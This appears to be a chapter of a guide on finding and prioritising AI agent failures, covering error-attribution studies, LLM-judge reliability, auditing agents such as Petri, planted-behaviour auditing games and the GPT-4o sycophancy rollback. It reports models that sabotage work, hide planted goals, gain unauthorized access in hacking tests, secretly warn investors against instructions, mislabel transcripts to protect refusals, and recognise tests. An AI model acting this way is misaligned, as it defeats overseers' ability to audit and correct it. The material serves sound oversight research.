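Models find planted errors much more easily than natural ones, perhaps because each run contains one clean fault. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, also found that some answers in Who&When Pro were leaked. In 636 of the 811 runs from one agent system, a planning log showed which step the builders had altered. Guo and colleagues removed the log entries and still located 80.9% of the planted errors in that system's runs, so the leak doesn't explain their high score. Their method scored far lower on natural failures, at 54.0% for automatically generated agent teams and 31.0% for a hand-built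 one. The shop's failures will be natural, so the 80% figures are weak evidence of how well a model would do there.

A model that finds the right step may still misclassify the error. On the planted errors, Deng and colleagues' system chose the right failure mode only 41.0% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in 270 failed runs by agents that work from images. Their best setup, GPT-5.6 Sol running in the Codex agent software, scored 75.7 out of 100 for citing evidence, but only 39.3 for locating the original error and 35.6 for classifying it. A reviewer who only checks that the cited evidence is in the transcript will usually find it there, and may accept a wrong explanation.

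Jarmak suggests using models to decide where a person looks first and leaving the verdict to the person. That seems right for now, and it is cheap. Guo and colleagues estimate that their analysis of 1,228 failed runs cost about $1.90. The verdict also depends partly on facts outside the transcript. Suppose the refund assistant pays a refund on day 34 because the order system gave it the delivery date instead of the purchase date. Whether the assistant is at fault depends on whether the shop had made it responsible for checking the date.

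The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to change it and run the case again. *CARE* (2026), which covers commercial customer-service agents, describes replaying a failed case while varying the model, its written instructions and its tools independently. If the cause still can't be isolated, the case stays labeled "unknown" or "multi-cause". In the day-34 case, the shop would correct the date and replay the conversation. If the assistant then refuses the refund, the shop should repair the order system rather than train the assistant to distrust dates, which would only teach it to work around a broken tool.

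### Inventing the categories

Software can also sort failures into groups before anyone has named them. The usual method first turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering program then looks for groups of failures with similar embeddings.

Applied to raw conversations, this tends to group them by topic, which hides failures that cut across topics. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, deal with this problem in a system that writes test questions for a model and sorts the ones it gets wrong. The sorting has four steps:

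1. A language model compares each wrong answer with the correct one and describes the error.
2. The system makes an embedding of the question and the error description together, so that failures group partly by how the model went wrong.
3. A clustering program finds the dense groups and sets aside any failure that fits none of them.
4. A language model names each group. It sees a few typical failures, plus some from the group's edge, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly.

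The pairs in the last step keep the names from becoming too broad. If a model fails at percentages only when the total changes halfway through a problem, the percentage questions it answered correctly show that "bad at percentages" is too broad.

The groups were finer than those from existing benchmarks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the benchmark failures formed two groups averaging 114 failures each, while those the new system found formed 11 groups of about 14. But across five models, the clustering left out between 31.7% and 50.5% of the failures. Rare failures are especially likely to be left out, since a group needs several similar cases. The shop would have to read the ungrouped failures too, because a refund sent to a stranger's card may happen only once.

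The method also needs questions with a known correct answer, such as "What is 15% of 80?", because the first step compares outputs against that answer. A customer's request for an exception on day 34 usually has no such answer, so the model would base its error description on its own idea of a good reply.

Another approach is to have several models draft the categories and people revise them. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, OPPO's AI Agent Team (2025) used this approach on about 1,000 reports by agents that search the web and write up what they find. The team had five models from different developers write notes on what had gone wrong, hoping each would catch different problems. It then merged similar notes into concepts and dropped the rare ones, which left 51. Three human experts labelled samples of the transcripts in several rounds, each followed by about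 five hours of discussion, and reduced the list to 14 categories. These categories needed no additions when applied to 36 transcripts from two other agents.

That last check is weak evidence, since saturation is easy to overrate. The team had also primed the models with failure types from earlier studies, which would steer them towards known problems. Dropping rare concepts keeps a list manageable but risks losing the very failures that nobody had thought of.

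Grouping can hide common problems too. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) gives the example of users who keep complaining of "lag". A model files the complaints under "performance issues", so the team never sees that slow responses are a separate, recurring problem. In another example, a model groups "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as "login issues", although one is a stability problem and the other a speed problem, and they need different fixes. A model could similarly group the refund assistant's invented claim forms and payment dates under "inaccurate information", hiding two distinct failures.

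These examples are hypothetical, and Husain and Shankar don't measure how often models group this badly. But the mistake is easy to make, because a good grouping depends on what the team intends to do with it, which may not be clear from the notes alone. Husain and Shankar want a person to check every group that a model proposes. This means opening several transcripts from each group, since the name "login issues" looks sensible by itself.

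Borrowing a published list of failure categories is no safer. Jarmak's first set of categories for a collection of agent runs left out the failure modes that dominated those runs, although public lists covered related ones. A later version, built from their transcripts, separated the failures along more dimensions. This is one engineer's experience, and the published data don't include the labels needed to check it.

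### A category that depended on the instructions

In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) set out to measure a failure mode called "compositional collapse" but ended up testing the model that did the labelling. In compositional collapse, a model notices a necessary part of a problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, and then drops or misuses it. Twelve models attempted variations on eight basic school-level maths problems in eleven languages, which produced 2,316 graded records, including 1,546 failures.

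Claude Sonnet 5 read each answer with the question and the correct result, judged whether the answer was right, and looked separately for evidence of collapse, "reasoning drift" (a good start, then an error that spreads) and broken formatting. Each failure then went through a series of tests, starting with collapse, and the first match determined its only label. Collapse was the most common label for all twelve models.

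This ranking depended heavily on the order of the tests. Half of the failures (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, nearly always collapse and drift. Testing for collapse first puts 76.4% of all failures in that category, while testing for it last leaves only the 26.4% with evidence of collapse alone. When Beesetty tested for drift before collapse and changed nothing else, the most common failure changed in eleven of the twelve models.

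Beesetty also compared the inspector with native speakers, one for each language, who judged 179 transcripts without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (kappa 0.932). For the 142 answers they judged wrong, they also said whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it (collapse). On this, their agreement with the inspector was barely better than chance (kappa 0.093). The inspector reported collapse in 66.2% of these transcripts and the native speakers in 36.6%.

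Such a low kappa could mean that the category is too vague for people to apply consistently, or that the inspector applied it badly. To find out which, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 transcripts independently. These reviewers marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, kappa was 0.659 between the two sets of human labels and at most 0.094 between either set and the inspector's. People could therefore apply the category fairly consistently, and the low kappa came from the inspector applying it badly.

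A second model would have been a poor substitute for the second group of people, because two models can share a mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the inspector's prompt, agreed with the inspector at 0.333 but with the people at 0.090 or less.

Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the instructions written for the human reviewers, word for word. On the 106 transcripts where it and both reviewers gave a definite answer, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the human level. It now reported collapse in 44.3% of cases, compared with 40.5% to 42.1% for the human reviewers.

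The two sets of instructions differed in four ways. The inspector's original definition covered details that a model had "noticed or invented", while the people's covered only noticed ones. The inspector had to search every transcript for every failure mode, which may make it more likely to report one, whereas the people answered one yes-or-no question. The people also had an example, and only the inspector was explicitly told to judge against the reference answer. Beesetty didn't test which difference mattered most.

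Two groups of people failed to reproduce the inspector's original labels, even though the prompt looked reasonable and the inspector quoted evidence for them. Better instructions fixed most of the problem without a better model. Beesetty could tell that the labels needed fixing, and that the fix had worked, only because people had labelled the same transcripts. However, both groups and the corrected inspector worked from the same example, so they may all have interpreted the category in the same narrow way. The study also covers only one category, in school maths.

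The disagreements also led to the discovery of translation errors in two problems. Overall, the inspector reported collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of people, but most of the excess came from the one round that used those problems, where the ratio was 4.18. Outside that round, it was 1.17. Beesetty read the two problems and found that the Bengali and Chinese translations had lost a few words. In English, a man's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", and the question asks what share of all the puppies are spotted. The translations mentioned 13 puppies but no spots. The correct answer to the English question is 89%, but the translated text supports 11%, and every model scored zero on these problems in both languages.

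The inspector labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese answers as collapse, while the two groups of people gave that label to four and eight. One of the Chinese-speaking reviewers explained in an unprompted note that the model had counted the puppies as spotless because the question didn't mention spots. The inspector had no category for a faulty question, so the fault appeared in the statistics as bad reasoning. An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation had missed the fault because all the numbers were intact. The defect explains much of the difference in counts but little of the disagreement over individual transcripts, since kappa was still only 0.180 without that round.

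### Four cheap checks

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates between models. They would work equally well when the shop compares this month's failures with last month's.

1. **Count the overlaps.** Have the model look for each failure mode separately, and report how many failures show evidence of more than one. If half of them do, a chart that gives each failure a single label means little.
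2. **Change the order.** If a program picks one label by running tests in sequence, run it again on the same verdicts with the order reversed. If the most common failure changes, report the share of failures with any evidence of each category instead.
3. **Have people label a sample without seeing the model's labels.** Give them and the model the same instructions, and include hard cases. When Beesetty had results from only six languages, the inspector and the people reported collapse at similar rates, 62.1% and 58.6%, because the models happened to do best in those languages. A second person should label the same sample. If the two people agree with each other and not with the model, rewrite the model's instructions. If they disagree with each other, clarify the category first.
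4. **Trace one-sided disagreements to the transcripts behind them.** If the model reports a failure far more often than people do, split the cases by language, product or type of request, and read those where the gap is widest. The shop might find that nearly all the extra "wrong amount" labels come from orders paid in euros, and that the price list the model was checking against is in pounds.

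## Sending AI agents to search for failures

Reading and sorting transcripts can only reveal failures that have already happened. If no customer has yet asked the online shop to refund a gift, the month's 10,000 conversations can't show how the assistant would respond. An auditing agent can play that customer, and a team can run hundreds of these conversations at once.

AI developers mostly use such agents to look for more serious problems. Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs an *alignment audit*, a search for tendencies its developers didn't intend, such as flattery, deception or a hidden goal. In 2025 Anthropic gave two reasons for automating part of this work: audits take a lot of researchers' time, and it is hard to know whether an audit has caught everything.

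### How Petri works

With Anthropic's Petri, a test of the refund assistant would have four steps.

1. Someone at the shop writes a *seed instruction*, such as: "Play a customer whose kettle broke 34 days after purchase. Accept the refusal, then ask what else you can do."
2. The auditor model turns the seed into a scene. It writes standing instructions for the target (the model under test), invents tools such as an order database, and sends the first message as the customer.
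3. The target replies and calls the tools, and the auditor makes up whatever the tools return. If one line of questioning leads nowhere, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. It can also write the opening words of the target's reply and let the target continue from there.
4. The judge model scores the finished transcript on several dimensions, such as deception and flattery, so that people can sort the transcripts before reading them.

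People still choose the seeds and the scoring dimensions, and both limit what the search can find. Petri's judge could miss the invented claim form, as the shop's three checks did. A dimension for false statements might help, but only if someone also told the judge which forms the shop has.

The invented tools can hide failures too. If the auditor's payment system confirms every refund instantly and the real one takes two days, the test won't reveal that the assistant announces refunds too early.

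When Anthropic launched Petri, it piloted the tool on 14 models with 111 seed scenarios. Anthropic described the scores as very provisional, because 111 scenarios leave many unusual situations untested and the scoring dimensions don't cover everything it wants from a model.

In some of the pilot's scenarios, a model with a routine job at a fictional company came across evidence of wrongdoing and tried to expose it. Anthropic had seen this behaviour before and used Petri to find out what drives it, changing one feature of the scenario at a time. Models blew the whistle less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, or when the company's leaders weren't complicit. Some blew the whistle even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as dumping clean water in the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that the models were following a familiar kind of story more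 than trying to prevent harm. Petri can run such comparisons quickly, but someone first has to think of including a harmless offence.

### Tests on planted failures

When an auditing agent finds nothing, the model may be fine or the agent may have missed a problem. Researchers can tell which if they already know whether the model has a failure, so they run *auditing games*. One team trains a failure into a model on purpose, and an auditor tries to find it without being told what it is.

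In 2025, Anthropic tested three agents on planted failures. The first, an investigator, had to uncover the secret goal of a model trained to conceal it. The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computations. Under realistic conditions, it succeeded 13% of the time. It tended to stick to its early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. That raised the success rate to 42%.

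The second agent started from a named behaviour and built a test to measure how often a model shows it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Most of the unsuccessful runs involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The third agent held hundreds of conversations to look for anything worrying, and found seven of 10 planted behaviours. It produced many potentially concerning transcripts that a person had to review, so the 70% recall measures the agent and the reviewer together.

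These agents did better at measurement than at discovery, although the tasks differ too much to compare the percentages directly. The investigator's scores may also be too high, because Anthropic tested it on the same game it was developed on. A planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. The third agent also found behaviour in the Claude 4 models that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into a state that Anthropic calls "spiritual bliss".

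AI agents make it possible to compare auditing tools properly, because a fresh copy of an agent can play the same auditing game any number of times, whereas a person knows the answer after playing once. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools this way using 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to a country, and made four versions of each by varying the training.

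The researchers also trained the models not to admit their behaviour. Before this step, models that had learned the behaviour from written documents admitted it in reply to about 51% of test questions. The more effective of two training methods reduced this to about 2%, so an auditor would learn little by asking them about it.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave an investigator agent 13 sets of tools and ran it 16 times with each set on every model, for a total of 11,648 investigations. The agent could submit up to 10 guesses, and it succeeded if any described the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded about 37% of the time, mostly on behaviours such as flattery that show up in nearly every reply. The best tools raised this to just over 50%.

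Those tools had a second model write a varied batch of prompts, ran them all through the target, and gave the agent the full set of prompts and replies. This helped expose one planted behaviour, in which the target lavished praise on researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An agent that never mentions Anthropic sees nothing odd. With one of the tools, the target wrote messages that a user might send, and because it had been trained on conversations with Anthropic staff, in some of them the user began by saying they worked there. When the agent sent these messages back to the target, the praise appeared.

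Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easier models. The best was an *activation oracle*, a model that answers questions about another model's internal activity. For one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, the oracle raised the success rate from 0% to 88%. On other models, its answers were sometimes too vague or unreliable to help much.

### Why agents with the right evidence missed the answer

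Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, to see whether its output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Often it did, and the agent still failed. They give three reasons:

- The agent used a good tool only five or 10 times, then went back to ordinary chat.
- Some tools produced false signs of trouble, and the agent spent its time on those.
- The agent saw the planted behaviour but took it for an incidental quirk.

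More runs or firmer instructions might fix the first problem, but the last is harder to fix. An agent auditing the refund assistant could read three conversations that mention a claim form and flag none of them, because shops often have claim forms. The shop's own reader wrote "Do we have one??" beside the first of these conversations and could ask a colleague.

The agent also found planted behaviours much more easily in models that had learned them from documents than in models that had learned them from example conversations. Because the way a behaviour was planted mattered this much, it is hard to predict how often the same agent would find a failure that nobody planted.

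### A blind audit of five models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's whole auditing procedure, including its human reader, would catch a model working against the company. They prepared five models based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, one on blatant examples and two on mostly subtler ones, but had not been trained to hide it from auditors. The other two were harmless.

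Anthropic's internal version of Petri then audited the models with the settings the company uses before a real release, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Samuel Bowman, a co-author of the paper who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. That is enough time to read about 40 transcripts at three minutes each.

Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The harmless models had also raised some suspicion. One had written a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, but Bowman found no other examples of clear sabotage.

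Petri also produced a written summary and a set of average scores for each model. On their own, these exposed only the saboteur trained on blatant examples. The other two saboteurs looked much like the harmless models.

The judge almost always flagged the sabotage correctly when it scored and summarized individual transcripts, but Petri lost this evidence against those two when it combined the results. The overall summaries left out the incriminating transcripts, and the average scores barely changed because all five models often misbehaved in erratic ways unrelated to sabotage.

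Suppose, for example, that a judge scores 2,100 transcripts from 0 to 10, and a model's ordinary erratic behaviour scores 2 on average. If 20 of the transcripts contain clear sabotage and each scores 9, the overall average rises only to 2.07. But anyone who sorts the transcripts by score will see those 20 near the top.

Bowman did roughly this by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Many of the incriminating ones scored highly for "unprompted bizarre behavior", a dimension that wasn't about sabotage. Apparently, a score for general strangeness can lead a reader to a specific problem that the other dimensions don't reveal. The shop could add a similar dimension, and it should include the 20 worst transcripts alongside the average in every monthly report.

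This is limited evidence for a developer, because it was one audit by one experienced person, and someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right once in 32 tries on average. Bowman also didn't discover during the game that one saboteur stated its aim outright when it had to complete a sentence about its next deployment.

The saboteurs were also easier to catch than a careful one would be. None had been trained to hide its sabotage, and they also misbehaved in some programming work unrelated to Anthropic. If a model did only slightly worse work than it could, each transcript would look like an honest mistake. Reading the worst transcripts would then not be enough, and an auditor would have to compare average performance across many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues haven't seen their current agents do this kind of investigation well.

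The finding that a person was necessary also depends on the noisy baseline. The released version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves far less than any of the five models. If the harmless models had been as well behaved, the saboteurs' averages would have stood out and the agent would have sufficed. In the invented example, the same 20 transcripts would raise an average from 0.2 to 0.28, which is much easier to spot. But a developer can't count on its next model being that well behaved. Even the two harmless models had high scores compared with the released model, so a simple alarm on the average could have flagged them as well.

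### Searches that skip the right transcripts

Agents can also search existing transcripts, but they can lose evidence before anyone scores it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

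Anthropic wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it relied on an agent to search about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The agent found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, staff found a set the search had missed. Claude had internet access in these runs too, and one of them contained a fourth incident.

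Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. The result is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of recall. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search could miss other kinds of incidents that leave different signs.

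### How researchers used Petri in 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for serious misbehaviour in models from six developers. They thought of situations in which an agent could do harm, wrote them up as simulated workplaces, ran them in Petri and reviewed the transcripts by hand. They report four kinds of failure: secretly changing code, helping a user commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts, and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

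For each case, they wanted to know whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or had understood the conflict and gone ahead anyway, since these need different remedies. They considered what the model appeared to believe and what else it could have done, and compared the run with similar ones. They also read the model's written reasoning, but with caution, because it may not reflect what drove the behaviour.

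The fraud scenario shows why Lynch and colleagues needed more than a score. A fictional company founder asks an agent to help close down the business and to hide a suspicious payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 removed the payment from a company file but later refused to invent a record of the board approving it. In another, it refused to send investors a misleading figure. In a third, it secretly warned the investors, even though the founder had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues count both the help and the secret warning as failures, and think the model should simply have refused to continue. A judge that checked only whether the model had helped with fraud would have counted the warning as a success.

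During the manual review, Lynch and colleagues also noticed that an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was mislabelling transcripts in which a Claude model had stopped or delayed an experiment on ethical grounds, against explicit instructions. They followed up by having a judge label 18 transcripts of similar refusals as compliant or non-compliant with the instructions. The correct label was always non-compliant.

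When the researchers added to the prompt that this label would be used to discourage such refusals in future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. The rate was 16.7% when they attached that consequence to the other label. The judges often mentioned the consequence in their written reasoning. Petri's auditor showed the same pattern when the researchers asked it to label its audits.

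Stricter definitions greatly reduced the problem, to 6.7% for the same model. The researchers had also picked refusals that Claude models were likely to defend, so the rates are weak evidence of how a judge would grade refund conversations. Still, someone had to read a transcript to see that its label was wrong, because a table of labels alone would not have revealed the fault. Teams also read transcripts when they check a judge against human labels.

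Petri can also be used to test fixes. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used it to check whether fixes devised by AI agents still worked outside the benchmarks on which the agents had been trying to improve scores.

### Running the same test again

The same prompt can produce a failure in one run and good behaviour in the next. In the scenario with the founder, GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs. A team that runs each scenario only once may therefore get the wrong impression of how the model behaves in it.

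In one serious example, Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

The formula for reading random transcripts applies to repeated runs as well. If the true rate is nine in 43, or 21%, a single run has a 21% chance of showing the failure, five runs have a 69% chance, and 10 runs have a 90% chance. Rarer failures need many more:

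| Share of runs with the failure | Chance of seeing it in 1 run | In 3 runs | In 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 21% | 21% | 51% | 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 64% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 18% |

Repeating a scenario uses up conversations that could have tested a new one. With 2,100 conversations, a team can try 700 scenarios three times each or 105 scenarios 20 times each. The first plan is better for discovery because it covers more kinds of situation, and the second is better for measurement. Lynch and colleagues first explored widely until they found a striking transcript, then ran that scenario 20 times on each model.

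In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, an AI company's research agent objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered in one of 20, and the other 10 models never did so in a total of 200 runs. By the 3/*n* rule, a model that never secretly interfered in 20 runs could still do so about 15% of the time. Lynch and colleagues therefore treat 20 runs as enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank the models. They had also refined the scenario against only some of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate in another model may mean that they hadn't found the version that would lead it to interfere.

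The shop can do this with a real conversation in which the assistant promised a claim form. It can cut the conversation off just before the promise and have the assistant write the next reply 20 times. If the promise comes back in eight of the 20 replies, the shop knows it wasn't a one-off and can repeat the test after the fix. Treutlein and colleagues replayed single turns from recorded work sessions in the same way to measure how often their saboteurs misbehaved.

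### Models that recognise a test

An auditing agent tests the target model in fictional scenarios, and the target may detect that they are fictional. A model that behaves well only when a scenario looks like a test would get good audit scores and then misbehave with real users.

Models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. In the Petri pilot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score by a slight margin, but Anthropic warned that the model's tendency to speculate about being tested complicated the comparison. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. Each model outside the Gemini family did so in at most two of 20 runs.

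Suspicion doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in seven of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion, and in four of the eight in which it didn't. These samples are too small to show whether suspicion affected its behavior. The model may treat a scene that seems unreal as a story, in which case an audit could overstate the danger. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model never mentioned a test, but they note that this can't rule out subtler forms of awareness.

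The problem also makes progress harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in hacking tests by the AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because their training had improved or because they recognised the evaluation. Good behaviour would look the same in a transcript either way, so more runs of the same test wouldn't settle the disagreement.

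A model can also make the opposite mistake. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions described a simulation, but the systems it broke into were real. Developers therefore can't treat misbehaviour as harmless just because the model had reason to think nothing was at stake.

Replaying real conversations probably helps, since they contain fewer clues than a scene written by a language model. It is less useful for dangers that have never occurred, because there are no real conversations to replay.

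### How much a clean audit can rule out

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive form of misalignment that it doesn't know about. The alignment assessment is one of four grounds for this claim, along with the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and the particular way it trained these models. The company acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than it expects.

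METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

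METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR didn't repeat any of the audits. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

If, as METR reasons, risk is low mainly because today's models can't do enough damage, that protection weakens as models become more capable. Developers would then have to rely more on audits, which models may also be better at recognising by then.

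## Deciding which failures matter

After reading, sorting and auditing, a team has a list of failure modes, often with a count for each. The list doesn't show which to fix first. A team that starts with the most common failure may spend a month on an annoyance while a rarer but dangerous one goes unfixed.

### Frequency and severity

Suppose the refund assistant's 10,000 monthly conversations include 600 answers that are too long, 100 that give the wrong refund deadline, and five that give dangerous advice, such as one telling a customer that a kettle with a scorched base is safe to use. The shop can compare these failures by estimating the average harm of each type and multiplying it by the number of cases.

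| Failure | Cases a month | Harm per case | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlong answer | 600 | $0.10 | $60 |
| Wrong deadline | 100 | $30 | $3,000 |
| Dangerous advice | 5 | $5,000 | $25,000 |

Ranking the failures by total harm reverses their ranking by frequency. The shop can count cases, but it has to judge how much harm each one does. An overlong answer might waste half a minute of a customer's time, which is worth $0.10 at $12 an hour. A customer who hears the wrong deadline may give up a $30 refund. The $5,000 figure might come from guessing that one customer in 100 follows the advice and has a fire that does $500,000 of damage.

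If only one customer in 1,000 has the fire, the harm per case falls to $500 and the total to $2,500, which ranks wrong deadlines first. The two failures do equal total harm at $600 per case. Overlong answers would have to cost $5 each, 50 times the estimate, to match wrong deadlines. So the shop doesn't need to settle exactly what half a minute is worth, but it should find out what customers do with safety advice.

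Ranking failures by cost also requires deciding whose losses count. A customer who gives up a $30 refund because of a wrong deadline saves the shop $30, so a ranking based on the shop's costs would count wrong deadlines as a benefit.

The most harmful failure in the table is also the rarest, and a random sample of 100 conversations has only about a 5% chance of containing it. Someone therefore has to consider which failures would be severe before counting any, and select the conversations that mention smoke, burns or electric shocks.

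Medicine already has scales that rate harm without putting a price on it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians sorted bad medical advice into the World Health Organization's five classes of harm, from none to death. Such a scale doesn't settle how many mild harms are as bad as one severe harm. People also agree less about severity than about correctness. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), raters of answers about eye disease had a kappa of 0.856 on whether an answer was accurate, but only 0.369 on how severe the harm was.

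A severe failure can also be an omission. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and most were omissions. The refund assistant could make a similar error by correctly refunding a scorched kettle but not telling the customer to unplug it. A reader who looks only for mistakes in what the assistant said could easily pass that conversation.

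Multiplying frequency by severity also assumes that enough small harms can outweigh a large one. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harm from language models, is based on the view that worst-case failures matter more than average behaviour. A shop that agrees could refuse to release any version that gives dangerous advice, regardless of the totals. It might still shorten the answers first if that takes only an afternoon and one line of instructions.

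### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version was *sycophantic*: it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed the update and released it anyway.

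OpenAI reviewed new versions in four main ways:

- For offline evaluations, it ran the model on sets of test prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- Its safety evaluations could block a launch. They dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Its most advanced models also went through red-teaming and tests for risks such as bioweapons.
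- In spot checks, known internally as "vibe checks", experienced staff talked with the model and judged whether it behaved as OpenAI intended.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the product.

The update did well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went ahead with the update anyway, mainly because of the positive signals from users.

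OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and it already discouraged the behaviour in its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. But none of its pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. By OpenAI's account, the testers hadn't explicitly named it either, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

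Press reports suggest the warning was more specific. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cites four employees who said users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If that is right, OpenAI knew about the failure and gave it too little weight. In both accounts people made the final decision, so human involvement alone didn't prevent the mistake.

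OpenAI said early on that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together made the model more sycophantic. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The company promised to block launches over behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to spot checks, add sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations and improve its other tests. It would let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

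The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was putting automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the vibe checks. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more sympathetic, because models that seem slightly strange are common, it is hard to tell what is wrong with them, and researchers habitually trust what they can measure.

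The testers turned out to be right about this update, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so nobody outside the company can work out how often a vibe check that raises doubts is right. If every doubt blocked a launch, OpenAI might rarely launch anything. A more workable rule would be to delay for a few days while the testers collect the transcripts that bothered them and try to name what these have in common. In this case, they could then have looked the behaviour up in the Model Spec and measured it.

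### Ratings from users

The A/B test and the vibe check both relied on people, but only the vibe check was human inspection. A user who clicks thumbs-up has enjoyed an answer. An expert tester compares the answer with a standard, knows some of the ways models go wrong, and sees many conversations instead of one.

Ratings also come too early to reflect some kinds of harm. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. If a model tells a user that their plan to quit their job is brilliant, the user may give a thumbs-up that evening and regret the decision a month later.

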